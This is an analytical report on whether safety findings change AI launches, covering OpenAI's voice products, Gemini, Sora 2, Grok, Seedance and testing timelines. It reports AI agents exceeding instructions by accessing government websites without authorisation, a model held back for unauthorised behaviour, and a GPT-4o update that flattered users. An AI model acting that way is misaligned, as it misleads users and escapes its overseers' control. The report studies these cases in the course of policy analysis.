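According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting in 2025 to extended conversations with ChatGPT. GPT‑4o was associated with several of the cases, and some also involved other AI models. These reports don't establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, and they aren't specifically about speech. But they describe a pattern that OpenAI's 2024 voice tests weren't designed to find, however much time testers had. In its review, OpenAI mentioned the risk of emotional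 attachment and promised further study, but didn't score that risk.

In October 2025 OpenAI added such tests for text, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health. OpenAI reported that the August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 on the first and 0.273 on the second. The version launched on 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926. The tests used difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often the model failed in ordinary use.

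The improvement suggests that OpenAI can change a model's behaviour quickly once it measures the problem. It may also partly reflect training aimed at the kinds of cases in the test. GPT‑Live's results give some reason to suspect this, because the model improved on emotional reliance only on the prompts that OpenAI had generated from its own policies.

OpenAI has come closer to the problem by simulating long conversations about self-harm. Digital Trends reports that, by OpenAI's own count, an older model followed the company's safety policies in 86% of its replies and newer models did so in about 99%. That is a large improvement, but a person in a long crisis may receive many replies. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, someone who received 100 of them would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster, so most people would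 see none and a few would see several, a difference that an average over all replies would not show.

A simulation also can't show whether someone stops seeing friends or sleeps less after months of talking to a product. To learn that, a developer would have to follow users over time with their consent and compare them with similar people who use the product less. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring emotional reliance after GPT‑Live's launch. That is the right stage for such work, but any findings would come too late for the launch review.

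### What outside testers have found

Outside tests have mostly concerned text. In 2024, the independent organisations METR and Apollo Research examined GPT‑4o's ability to act by itself and its capacity for deception, but neither focused on speech. Digital Trends reports that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT‑5.2 substantially safer than GPT‑4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that GPT‑5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results support OpenAI's claim that its text models have improved. GPT‑Live passes some questions to a text model but handles quick conversation itself, so the findings may not apply to much of what its users hear.

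The campaign group Common Sense Media was less favourable about ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced on 18 August 2026. It tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, using accounts registered to teenagers, and consulted child psychiatrists and a paediatrician. TechRadar's *'Unacceptable risk'* reports that ChatGPT failed to direct users to suitable help in more than 25% of the situations where the experts thought it should. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay but still talked as if it had feelings and moods. Common Sense Media recommended that OpenAI restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems.

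In the tests TechRadar reported, the researchers spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders on new accounts linked to a parent's account, and none of those conversations triggered a notification. They eventually received alerts, but only on older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations. TechRadar doesn't say whether the researchers used the voice feature, but their results are still relevant to GPT‑Live because OpenAI also relies on notifications to parents as a safeguard for speech.

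OpenAI's system may need a long account history before it alerts a parent. This would reduce false alarms, but it could delay an alert about a teenager who is in danger on the first day of use. A developer could measure the delay before launch by running the same conversation on new and older accounts and recording when, if ever, the system alerts the parent.

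## Have safety findings changed a launch?

A bad test result protects people only if the company acts on it, for example by postponing the launch or leaving out a function. Companies also change products after launch, when outsiders find a fault the review missed or object to something the company had decided to accept. The table compares six cases involving speech, images or video with two involving text.

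| Case | Shown | First released | Widely released | Reason given | What changed | Before or after public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode, speech in ChatGPT | 13 May 2024 | 30 July 2024, small trial | 24 September 2024, paying users outside Europe | Refusal of certain content, user experience, server capacity | The trial started a month late | Before |
| Sky, a preset voice in ChatGPT | 25 September 2023 | 25 September 2023 | Late 2023 | Respect for Scarlett Johansson's concerns | OpenAI withdrew the voice in May 2024 | After |
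| Gemini's images of people | Early February 2024 | Early February 2024 | Early February 2024 | Inaccurate and offensive images | Google switched the function off for six months | After |
| Sora 2, a video app | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025, by invitation | Later in 2025 | Feedback from users and rights holders | Copyright owners now had to opt in | After |
| Grok's editing of photographs on X | December 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025 | Sexual images made without consent | xAI restricted the function, then blocked such edits | After |
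| Seedance 2.0's voices from photographs | February 2026 | February 2026 | Suspended within days | Risk of misuse | ByteDance suspended the function | After |
| GPT‑4o update, text | 25 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | Within days | Excessive flattery | OpenAI withdrew the update | After |
| GPT‑6.1 Astra, text | Not shown | Held back | Held back | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | OpenAI postponed the release | Before |

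Only two of the eight changes were made before the public had access. One was the delay of Advanced Voice Mode, the main example of a developer postponing a speech feature it had already advertised.

### The delay of Advanced Voice Mode

When OpenAI demonstrated GPT‑4o's speech in May 2024, the model sang, calmed a user who was nervous about giving a talk, and read stories dramatically (Axios, 2024). It also helped with a written maths problem that a researcher showed it through a phone camera. Subscribers got the model that week, but without these abilities. Two days after the event, Willison pointed out that the release included neither the new speech nor the new image output (*ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, 2024).

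OpenAI said subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its standard paid plan, would get the upgraded Voice Mode within weeks as an "alpha", or early trial. On 25 June it postponed the trial. According to the full statement in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* (2024), OpenAI had planned to start with a small group in late June but needed another month "to reach our bar to launch". It said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, working on the user experience, and preparing its servers to answer millions of people without a lag.

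The statement described the small trial as part of iterative deployment. OpenAI planned to expand the group based on feedback and give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn, if the product met its "high safety and reliability bar". It had also demonstrated video and screen sharing in May, but said these would come separately and gave no date.

Several news reports emphasised safety over the other reasons for the delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Delays Launch of Voice Assistant to Address Safety Issues* (2024) mentioned only safety in its headline, although the article also covered server capacity. Indianapolis Business Journal's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant, citing safety testing* reported that OpenAI needed more time for safety testing. The Independent's *OpenAI delays release of new voice for ChatGPT* reported that the servers might not be ready either, and that OpenAI hadn't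 explained what its safety and reliability checks were. Some users responded to the announcement by saying that the company should have delayed the demonstration instead.

The trial began with a small number of Plus subscribers on 30 July, 78 days after the demonstration. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it had limited the model to four preset voices and added safeguards against requests for violent or copyrighted content. OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing, although the May demonstration had included singing.

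On 24 September, OpenAI began rolling out Advanced Voice to all subscribers to Plus and Team, its plan for small businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* lists the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein as exceptions. The Decoder (2024) reported that many of the abilities shown in the May demonstration were still missing. Plus subscribers in the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein got access on 22 October. Neowin's *ChatGPT mobile apps now support video and screensharing in Advanced Voice mode* reports that video and screen sharing followed in December, nearly seven months after the demonstration, but again not in the EU.

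### How much of the delay was due to safety

OpenAI didn't rank its three reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many of the roughly 30 extra days were due to safety. OpenAI could have published the same statement if the refusals had been ready in June but the servers had not.

The need for server capacity for millions of people doesn't explain very well why a trial with a small group had to wait. OpenAI could have run that trial on a fraction of the computing power, and the group it chose in July was also small. It may have wanted to test the full system before anyone used it, but refusals and the user experience seem more likely reasons for the first month of delay.

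OpenAI's test results also suggest that safety work changed the product. The released version of GPT‑4o was more reliable than an early version at refusing to identify speakers by voice. The outside red teamers finished in late June, at about the time OpenAI postponed the trial, and their findings may have prompted the delay. But OpenAI didn't say this, and it hasn't dated the early version, so the improvement could have come before the delay.

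Capacity is a better explanation than safety findings for the eight weeks between the small trial and the wider release, since OpenAI was expanding access from a few users to all its subscribers. The improvements it advertised in September were customised instructions, memory, more voices and better accents, all of which concern quality. OpenAI didn't mention any change in the safeguards resulting from the trial in that announcement.

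Europe probably waited longer for legal reasons. A model that imitates its user is as dangerous in the US as in Europe, but the excluded countries all have the EU's data-protection law or a very similar one. Anyone who judged OpenAI's caution by the European release date would therefore overestimate it.

The delay still counts in OpenAI's favour. It disappointed paying customers, and Bloomberg called it a possible setback in an increasingly crowded market. OpenAI also accepted a narrower product than the one it had shown. The company could have blamed the servers and had little to gain from inventing a safety problem, so the model's failure to refuse things it should refuse was at least part of the reason for the delay. Of the cases involving speech, images and video, this is the only one in which a developer said before any customer had access that its safeguards weren't ready.

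Invited testers used the feature before subscribers did, so a smaller stage had already served its purpose. The delay would have been less awkward if OpenAI had postponed the demonstration until those testers had finished. OpenAI would have lost the publicity in May, and the public would never have known about the delay.

### The withdrawal of Sky

The May demonstration led to another change within a week. Sky was one of five preset voices OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in September 2023. After the demonstration, many listeners thought Sky sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her".

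Johansson said in a statement that Altman had asked her to be a voice of ChatGPT the previous September and that she had declined. Gerut (2024) reports in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" when she heard the demonstration. Her lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice to ask exactly how it had made the voice. OpenAI then "reluctantly agreed", in her words, to take Sky down.

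OpenAI denied that it had imitated her. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives its version of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | A casting agency invites actors to apply and gets more than 400 submissions in under a week |
| June and July 2023 | The five chosen actors record their voices in San Francisco |
| 11 September 2023 | Altman asks Johansson to become a sixth voice, and she declines a week later |
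| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI launches the five voices |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman contacts Johansson's team again |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates GPT‑4o's speech |
| 15 May 2024 | OpenAI and her team begin to discuss her concerns |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI pauses Sky |

The Washington Post largely confirmed the part about casting. Its investigation, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, found that the advertisement specified "warm, engaging" and "charismatic" voices but not a copy of Johansson's. The agent for the actress who voiced Sky told the Post that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client, according to Molla's *OpenAI hired the actress who is not Scarlett Johansson to voice “Sky”*. Some of the documents came from OpenAI, but the agent and the people involved in casting gave the Post their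 own accounts.

This evidence makes deliberate copying unlikely. It doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the resemblance by September 2023, when Altman approached Johansson. Molla guessed that he might have approached Johansson because he thought the similarity would get the company into trouble.

A small trial would probably not have prevented the dispute. Customers had been listening to Sky for almost eight months before OpenAI withdrew it, so the voice had already reached far more people than a trial would have. The demonstration triggered the dispute because it gave the voice more emotion and a much bigger audience, and the word "her" led that audience to think of Scarlett Johansson.

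OpenAI might have caught the problem by checking its five voices against a list of famous ones, like the "no-go voice list" it had proposed in March 2024. But it is hard to decide how similar two voices must be before one is barred. OpenAI said that the actress behind Sky was using her natural speaking voice, and a strict rule would stop her from selling it because someone more famous sounds similar. She may have lost money even without such a rule, since OpenAI said it would pay its actors for as long as it used their voices.

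OpenAI said it acted out of respect for Johansson and didn't claim to have found a danger. When a well-known person with lawyers objected, the company changed a launched product only four days after discussions began. Someone without fame or a lawyer might have waited longer.

### Gemini's images of people

Google launched image generation in its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024 without a comparable delay. Three weeks later it switched off images of people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Musk, had called the company "woke" because the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures.

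Social media posts had made the fault widely known by showing Gemini's images of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Gemini also often resisted requests for pictures of white people.

A Google executive explained the cause the day after the pause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan wrote that Google had adjusted the model to avoid the mistakes of earlier image tools, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted requests such as someone walking a dog to produce people of various ethnicities, but it had not allowed for requests where variety makes no sense, such as a historical scene. Over time the model also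 became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Google's precautions had therefore caused the fault. A review that only counted violent images, sexual images and stereotypes might have given this model an excellent score. To find the problem, testers would have had to request pictures of people in a particular time and place and check their accuracy.

GPT‑4o's imitation of its users was rare enough that a small group could miss it, but Gemini's fault appeared when people made ordinary requests, so testers wouldn't have needed many attempts to find it. The public found plenty of examples within three weeks. A trial with a few thousand customers would very likely have exposed the fault, and a few hundred employees might have done so too, if they had felt free to report pictures that looked wrong. A short trial could have ended too soon to reveal the model's growing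 caution, which Raghavan described as developing over time.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised his staff improved launch processes, better evaluations and more red teaming. NPR reported that he expected to relaunch the service within weeks, but Google took until late August. The delay suggests that the repair was harder than expected or that the company had become more careful.

The second launch was staged. Google's *New in Gemini* announced an early version for paying customers, at first only in English, with more users and languages to follow. Google said that it had improved its test sets and done further red teaming. The tool would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. Google had named a fault, changed its tests and adopted a smaller first stage, which meets the standard for learning from a release, but its first launch had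 in effect used the general public as testers.

### Sora 2 and the opt-out rule

OpenAI left more time between announcement and release for its first video model than for its second. It previewed the original Sora in early 2024 and released it that December (OpenAI, *Advanced Voice Mode gets video*, 2024). It announced Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and released it in a new app the same day.

Sora 2 did limit the number of users by requiring an invitation. But Ha (2025), in *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls*, reported that the app still rose quickly to the top of Apple's App Store chart. People without an invitation could also see the videos that users shared. A trial that produces the most popular app in the country is hardly small, and requiring invitations may even increase demand by making a product seem exclusive.

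The app had separate rules for people and for fictional characters. Users who wanted to appear in videos could record a "cameo", which let the model reproduce their face and voice, and anyone who didn't record one was supposed to be protected. Owners of copyrighted characters had to tell OpenAI that they objected. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) describes one result, in which a user put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*.

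Disney opted out of Sora 2, and users then found they couldn't generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. Many other characters remained available. OpenAI would not accept a single objection covering all of a studio's or artist's work, so an owner with hundreds of characters faced a lot of paperwork.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large film studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the studios'. Three days after the launch, Altman announced a change to an opt-in system, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. Copyright owners would have to agree before users could generate their characters.

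Altman presented this as a benefit of releasing the product. He wrote that OpenAI had "spent a lot of time discussing this before launch" but could now "do more than just theorize", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*. This is the argument for iterative deployment, and it may be true of some details. For example, OpenAI could hardly have known before launch which characters people would most want to use, or how many of the characters' owners would welcome the attention.

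The case for a smaller trial is less convincing for the main rule, the opt-out. Ha notes that OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about it before the launch, so it could have asked them what they thought. Film studios were already suing other companies over AI-generated images and video, so OpenAI could have predicted their objections without testing it on users. A smaller trial would have reduced the number of infringing videos, but it would not have revealed a problem that the company already knew about and had chosen to risk.

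The rule for people's likenesses was stricter, although OpenAI had to fix it too. Living people could refuse to record a cameo, but OpenAI allowed videos of dead historical figures, who had no way to consent. In October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made disrespectful ones and his estate complained. It also agreed to strengthen safeguards for living performers after the actor Bryan Cranston found that users had reproduced him without his consent. Red teamers could have found both gaps before launch by testing a list of famous names.

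In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app. Companies close products for many reasons, including cost and lack of interest, so the closure is not evidence that a safety review led to the decision. Any lessons about consent and copyright can only be applied in a later video product.

### Grok's edited photographs and Seedance's voices

People who never used Grok, xAI's chatbot, suffered most of the harm from it. In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress women in photos the women had posted. Grok often replied publicly, under the original photo, with a picture of the woman in a bikini or transparent clothing. Some of the people in these pictures appeared to be minors.

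On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, in effect returning to a more limited stage of release after the harm had occurred. Fewer people could now make the pictures, and a payment record might deter some of them, but subscribers could still make images that undressed strangers. Within a week, the company said it had also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including edits by subscribers.

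A limited first release would have reduced the number of victims, but even a hundred users could still have targeted any woman who had posted a photograph. xAI also didn't need such a release to discover the danger. Sexual imagery of real people had been a recognised risk of image models for years, and the previous August a journalist had found that Grok's video tool produced nude footage of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. A single tester could have used one photograph to find out whether the safeguard worked, and if xAI ran that test, it launched despite the result.

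In February 2026, a technology blogger uploaded a photograph of himself to Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. He got a video with a voice much like his own, although he had supplied no recording. ByteDance suspended the function within days.

Since a photograph doesn't contain a voice, the model may have learned to connect the blogger's face with his voice from his published videos. If so, ByteDance could have tested the function on hundreds of its own employees without finding the problem, because the model would have had no recordings of them to learn from. A useful test would have used photographs of people who often appear in online videos and compared the generated voices with their real ones.

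This function would also have bypassed the consent checks that other companies use for voice cloning, because there was no recording to check. A review based on earlier voice-cloning methods would have missed it. But the blogger found the fault soon after he got access to the model, so a trial with a few dozen well-known volunteers might have been enough to reveal it.

### Two text models for contrast

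On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o despite warnings from its own testers. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's own account, published the following week, its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had gone well, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Because the release review included no specific test for sycophancy, OpenAI had only these impressions to weigh against the good results. It went ahead with the release and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

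In this case, the rollout did include a smaller stage, but its results were misleading. People often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model can score highly in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. Similarly, if OpenAI judged a trial of a companionable new voice by how long people talked to it, an increase in emotional reliance would look like success.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. Its July 2026 review of GPT‑Live includes tests for emotional reliance but sets no minimum score. OpenAI reportedly launched GPT‑Live‑1.1 that autumn despite declines in several categories.

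GPT‑6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety finding that stopped a release. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Jain didn't mention servers or user experience, which OpenAI had mentioned in 2024.

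The company had more than one reason to be careful when it announced the delay. A week earlier, it had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The agents' actions had already shown what a persistent agent could do outside the laboratory, so a similar test result a year earlier might not have stopped a launch.

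OpenAI used the word "bar" in both its 2024 and 2026 statements but didn't say how high the bar was in either. Without a published threshold, an outsider can't tell whether GPT‑6.1 Astra did worse than earlier models or OpenAI had raised its standard. Either would be a good reason for delay, but they would lead to different expectations about the next launch, because a company that has raised its standard should also hold back a model that is only as good as its last one.

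Safety findings are less likely to change a launch when they arrive after it. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that OpenAI launched GPT‑4o in May 2024 before it had fully finished or verified its safety tests. According to an anonymous source, a safety researcher later found that the model might be a "high" risk for persuasion, not the "medium" risk OpenAI had announced. The company's rules did not allow it to release a model rated high.

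OpenAI answered that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the method of those tests, and kept the model in service. That may be right, since new tests often have faults. But OpenAI could have spent another week checking the method before the launch, whereas afterwards it would have had to take a product away from millions of people while it checked. This gave it a strong reason to look for a flaw in the test first.

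### The launches that nobody heard about

In all six cases where the change came after release, people outside the company had complained first. Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance then acted within days or weeks. None said that a scheduled check after launch had found the fault. These cases alone are not enough to conclude that release reviews seldom catch anything or that public anger prompts most changes.

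Counting only publicly known cases exaggerates this. Suppose a company's reviews catch 20 serious faults and miss five, all of which become news. The company repairs the 20 before launch and discloses only one of them, because it had already announced a launch date. An outsider would count six faults, five of them found after release, and conclude that the reviews catch one in six, when they actually catch four in five.

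Both delays in the table became public for reasons that had little to do with openness about safety. OpenAI had to explain the wait for Advanced Voice Mode because it had already shown the product publicly and promised it to subscribers. The Wall Street Journal first reported the delay of GPT‑6.1 Astra, according to Beaumont. If OpenAI had not shown the voice in May 2024, and nobody had talked to the Journal in 2026, the table would list no changes made before release.

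There is some evidence of less publicized delays. A source told Kahn and his colleagues that Murati, as chief technology officer, had sometimes postponed a model when safety teams asked for more time, despite the commercial teams' objections. The source didn't name the models or say what the tests had found. When the safety teams asked Murati for more time with GPT‑4o, she told them the date could not change.

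The same report describes a text model, o1, that OpenAI launched in September 2024 although some employees thought it neither consistent nor safe enough. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board committee that oversees safety, said the release had shown rigorous evaluation. An outsider who saw only the launch would not have known it was disputed. Similarly, some launches that never happened may have been stopped for good reasons.

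The record also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Most of the public cases involve images, video or a famous voice, which may reflect what spreads on social media more than which outputs do the most harm. A celebrity's voice or a picture of a Black Founding Father is easy to recognise and share. There is no similar clip or picture to share when a person slowly comes to depend on a talking chatbot.

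Developers could correct much of this without publishing anything dangerous. A system card could give the launch date planned when testing began, the actual launch date, and any finding that explains the difference. For Advanced Voice Mode, three lines would have shown whether OpenAI delayed the launch to improve the model's refusals or to add server capacity.

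## How far does competition shorten the review?

Competition could make a talking product more dangerous in three steps. A company launches earlier because of a rival's plans, the earlier date leaves less time for the review, and reviewers miss a fault they would have caught with more time. Evidence for one step doesn't prove the others. A company can launch early and still do a full review if it leaves out the riskiest function, and extra weeks of review achieve little if nobody tests for the fault.

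### What speech is worth to the companies

More than 150 million people used ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week in July 2026. OpenAI sees GPT‑Live as a step towards people mainly using AI by talking to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). Google said use of its live voice feature doubled in the year to April and spoken conversations were on average five times as long as written ones, according to UDN's *開口免打字 Big Tech押注語音主導AI未來*, which draws on Financial Times reporting.

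OpenAI also paid $6.5 billion for io, the hardware company of the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Liberal.gr's *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν ποντάρει σε νέα μοντέλα ήχου Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, which retells a report by The Information from around the start of 2026, links the purchase to a personal device that people would operate mainly by voice. UDN reports that OpenAI expects to launch its first device in early 2027. Part of the $6.5 billion paid for designers and other products, so the full sum overstates the investment in speech.

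Revenue from speech is hard to isolate because OpenAI includes voice in both free and paid ChatGPT accounts. Google's spending on speech is also hard to isolate, because its spoken assistant uses the same family of Gemini models as its other products (吕, 2026, *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*). Outsiders know the stakes are large, but they can't calculate what a week's delay would cost either company.

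### The launches of 2026

The table lists ten speech launches from 2026, and one text model that OpenAI released the day after GPT‑Live.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Product | Who got it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Alibaba | Qwen3‑TTS | Anyone, by download |
| January | Nvidia | PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model | Anyone, by download |
| May | OpenAI | GPT Realtime 2 and two related models | Developers |
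| 8 July | OpenAI | GPT‑Live | ChatGPT users worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT‑5.6, a text model | The public, after a limited preview |
| 10 September | OpenAI | GPT‑Live‑1 in the API | Developers |
| 23 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS | Cloud customers |
| October | OpenAI | GPT‑Live‑1.1 and Quip | ChatGPT users |
| October | Mistral | Voxtral 3 | Customers |
| 16 October | OpenAI | Prompt-to-voice | API customers |
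| 5 November | Meta | Voice in the Muse assistant | Users in the US |

Two launches in the same week are weak evidence that one company was reacting to the other. If ten launches fell at random over 45 weeks, there would be about a 66% chance that at least two shared a week. ETV Bharat's *AI Updates* (2026) reported that, on 5 November, Meta added a voice to Muse, Google released a new video model and Anthropic introduced a personal finance tool. Anthropic is unlikely to have rushed out its finance tool in response to Meta's voice feature.

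Six of the ten speech launches came in the eight weeks from 10 September, which is more than chance would usually produce. But three of the six were OpenAI's, and two of those extended GPT‑Live. The companies also had similar technical advances available, so they could have finished similar products at about the same time without reacting to one another.

The one-day gap in July also does not show that OpenAI rushed. *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that GPT‑5.6 had already appeared in June. OpenAI had limited that model to selected partners at the US government's request, so the date of its public release depended partly on the government. GPT‑Live also did not use GPT‑5.6 at first.

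There is better evidence that rivals affect what OpenAI works on. 吕 described Google and ByteDance as the leaders in live voice before July, and GPT‑Live as OpenAI's attempt to catch up. According to Liberal.gr, OpenAI had merged engineering, product and research teams to rebuild its audio models. Competition may have been one reason for the merger.

Still, according to the same report, OpenAI planned to release the new audio model in early 2026. The model was supposed to handle interruptions and speak while the user was speaking, which closely matches GPT‑Live, released in July. If they are the same model, OpenAI released it several months after the reported date, even though competitors already had comparable products. OpenAI may have needed the time for engineering, safety or both, but competition evidently didn't force it to launch on the original date.

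Showing that a rival caused a company to move a launch would require a schedule that changed after the company learned of the rival's plans. The Raines' lawyers allege such a change to GPT‑4o's launch in May 2024, but they haven't proved it.

### Months for GPT‑4 and days for later models

The main evidence that reviews have become shorter is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said the tests had become less thorough and the company was devoting fewer resources to reducing risks.

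OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT‑4, which it released in 2023, but only days, in some cases less than a week, with o3, a text model it was about to release, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called this "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious.

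OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could reasonably explain part of the change, since a program can put 10,000 prepared questions to a model overnight and the company can reuse them for the next model. But automation doesn't give outside experts more time to follow up on strange answers, which is how testers find problems the prepared questions miss.

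The comparison may also exaggerate the decline. GPT‑4 was a new generation, and OpenAI had little experience of testing anything like it. For o3, the company already had tests from earlier models. It also released models more often by 2025, so it could hardly spend six months testing each one and keep to its schedule. These points might justify shortening the tests from six months to a few weeks, but they are less convincing as a reason to give a tester only a few days.

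The testers can reliably report how much time they received, but less reliably why they received so little. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is plausible, but the leaders who set the dates may have had other reasons too, such as a customer's deadline or a shortage of computing power.

The report was about text models, and it is harder to tell how long OpenAI spent on the safety of GPT‑Live. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, say that OpenAI reworked the system behind its speech over six months. Neither their article nor the launch announcement gives the length of the safety tests, so the safety work could have taken the full six months or only the last week.

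### What extra time would find

A longer review helps testers find some faults. A person who had tested GPT‑4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A review lasting a few days might well have missed them. This is a single anonymous account, and the person didn't say publicly what the capabilities were.

Rare faults are different, because even much more testing by people would probably miss them. In the earlier example of a voice model that imitates its user once in 100,000 conversations, a hundred testers had about a 1% chance of hearing the fault. Four times as much testing would raise that to only about 4%. The company would do better to test many more conversations automatically, as long as those tests checked the sound of the voice.

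Before launching GPT‑Live, OpenAI tested it on a large number of real conversations. It sent a small but growing share of ChatGPT's voice sessions to both GPT‑Live and Advanced Voice Mode, but customers heard only Advanced Voice Mode. The test exposed several engineering faults that short tests had missed. For example, one supporting component became overloaded sooner than expected, and long conversations strained the system's memory.

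A silent test of this kind could shorten a safety review without weakening it. A test covering 300,000 conversations would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one instance of a fault that occurs once in 100,000. Uberti and Malkani report no safety findings from the test, and OpenAI may not have used it to look for any. The user responds to the old model, though, so the company can't see how a conversation with the new one would have developed. The test would therefore reveal little about emotional reliance.

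More time would also have achieved little in some of the public cases. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released its GPT‑4o update in April 2025, and another month of the same tests might have given the same good results. Shortening a review therefore probably lets through much more harm when testers are still finding faults than when they have run out of things to look for. A developer could help outsiders judge which was the case by publishing the date testers found each serious fault. If testers were still finding faults in the last week, the review was probably too short.

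### Rules that take a rival's release into account

Some developers have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what happens if another company develops or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm what the other company has done, and then meet three conditions:

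- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The clause applies the sceptics' argument about added harm to the most severe risks. The condition that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change is valuable because outsiders would learn that it had lowered its requirements. The condition on overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds, because a careless rival will already have raised that risk, so OpenAI would add less to it.

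Keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but those safeguards could still weaken considerably. Suppose three companies' safeguards score 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. If the two more careful companies both had this clause and met its other conditions, each could drop to just above 3. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

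A rival's release can also affect an ordinary review. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger from other companies' models. The framework's requirement of a public acknowledgement applies to changes in the safeguards OpenAI requires, so outsiders might not learn that the group had given a rival's model some weight in an ordinary decision.

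These rules have little bearing on most dangers of AI speech. The clause covers only the framework's severe-risk categories, which don't include voice cloning or emotional reliance. If a competitor launched a voice-cloning tool without a consent check, OpenAI could weaken its own check without using the clause or meeting the three conditions.

OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection, and that sentence contains no exception for rivals. The law may therefore limit how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, at least for the largest risks. The Preparedness Framework may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August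 2026 that it was rewriting that framework.

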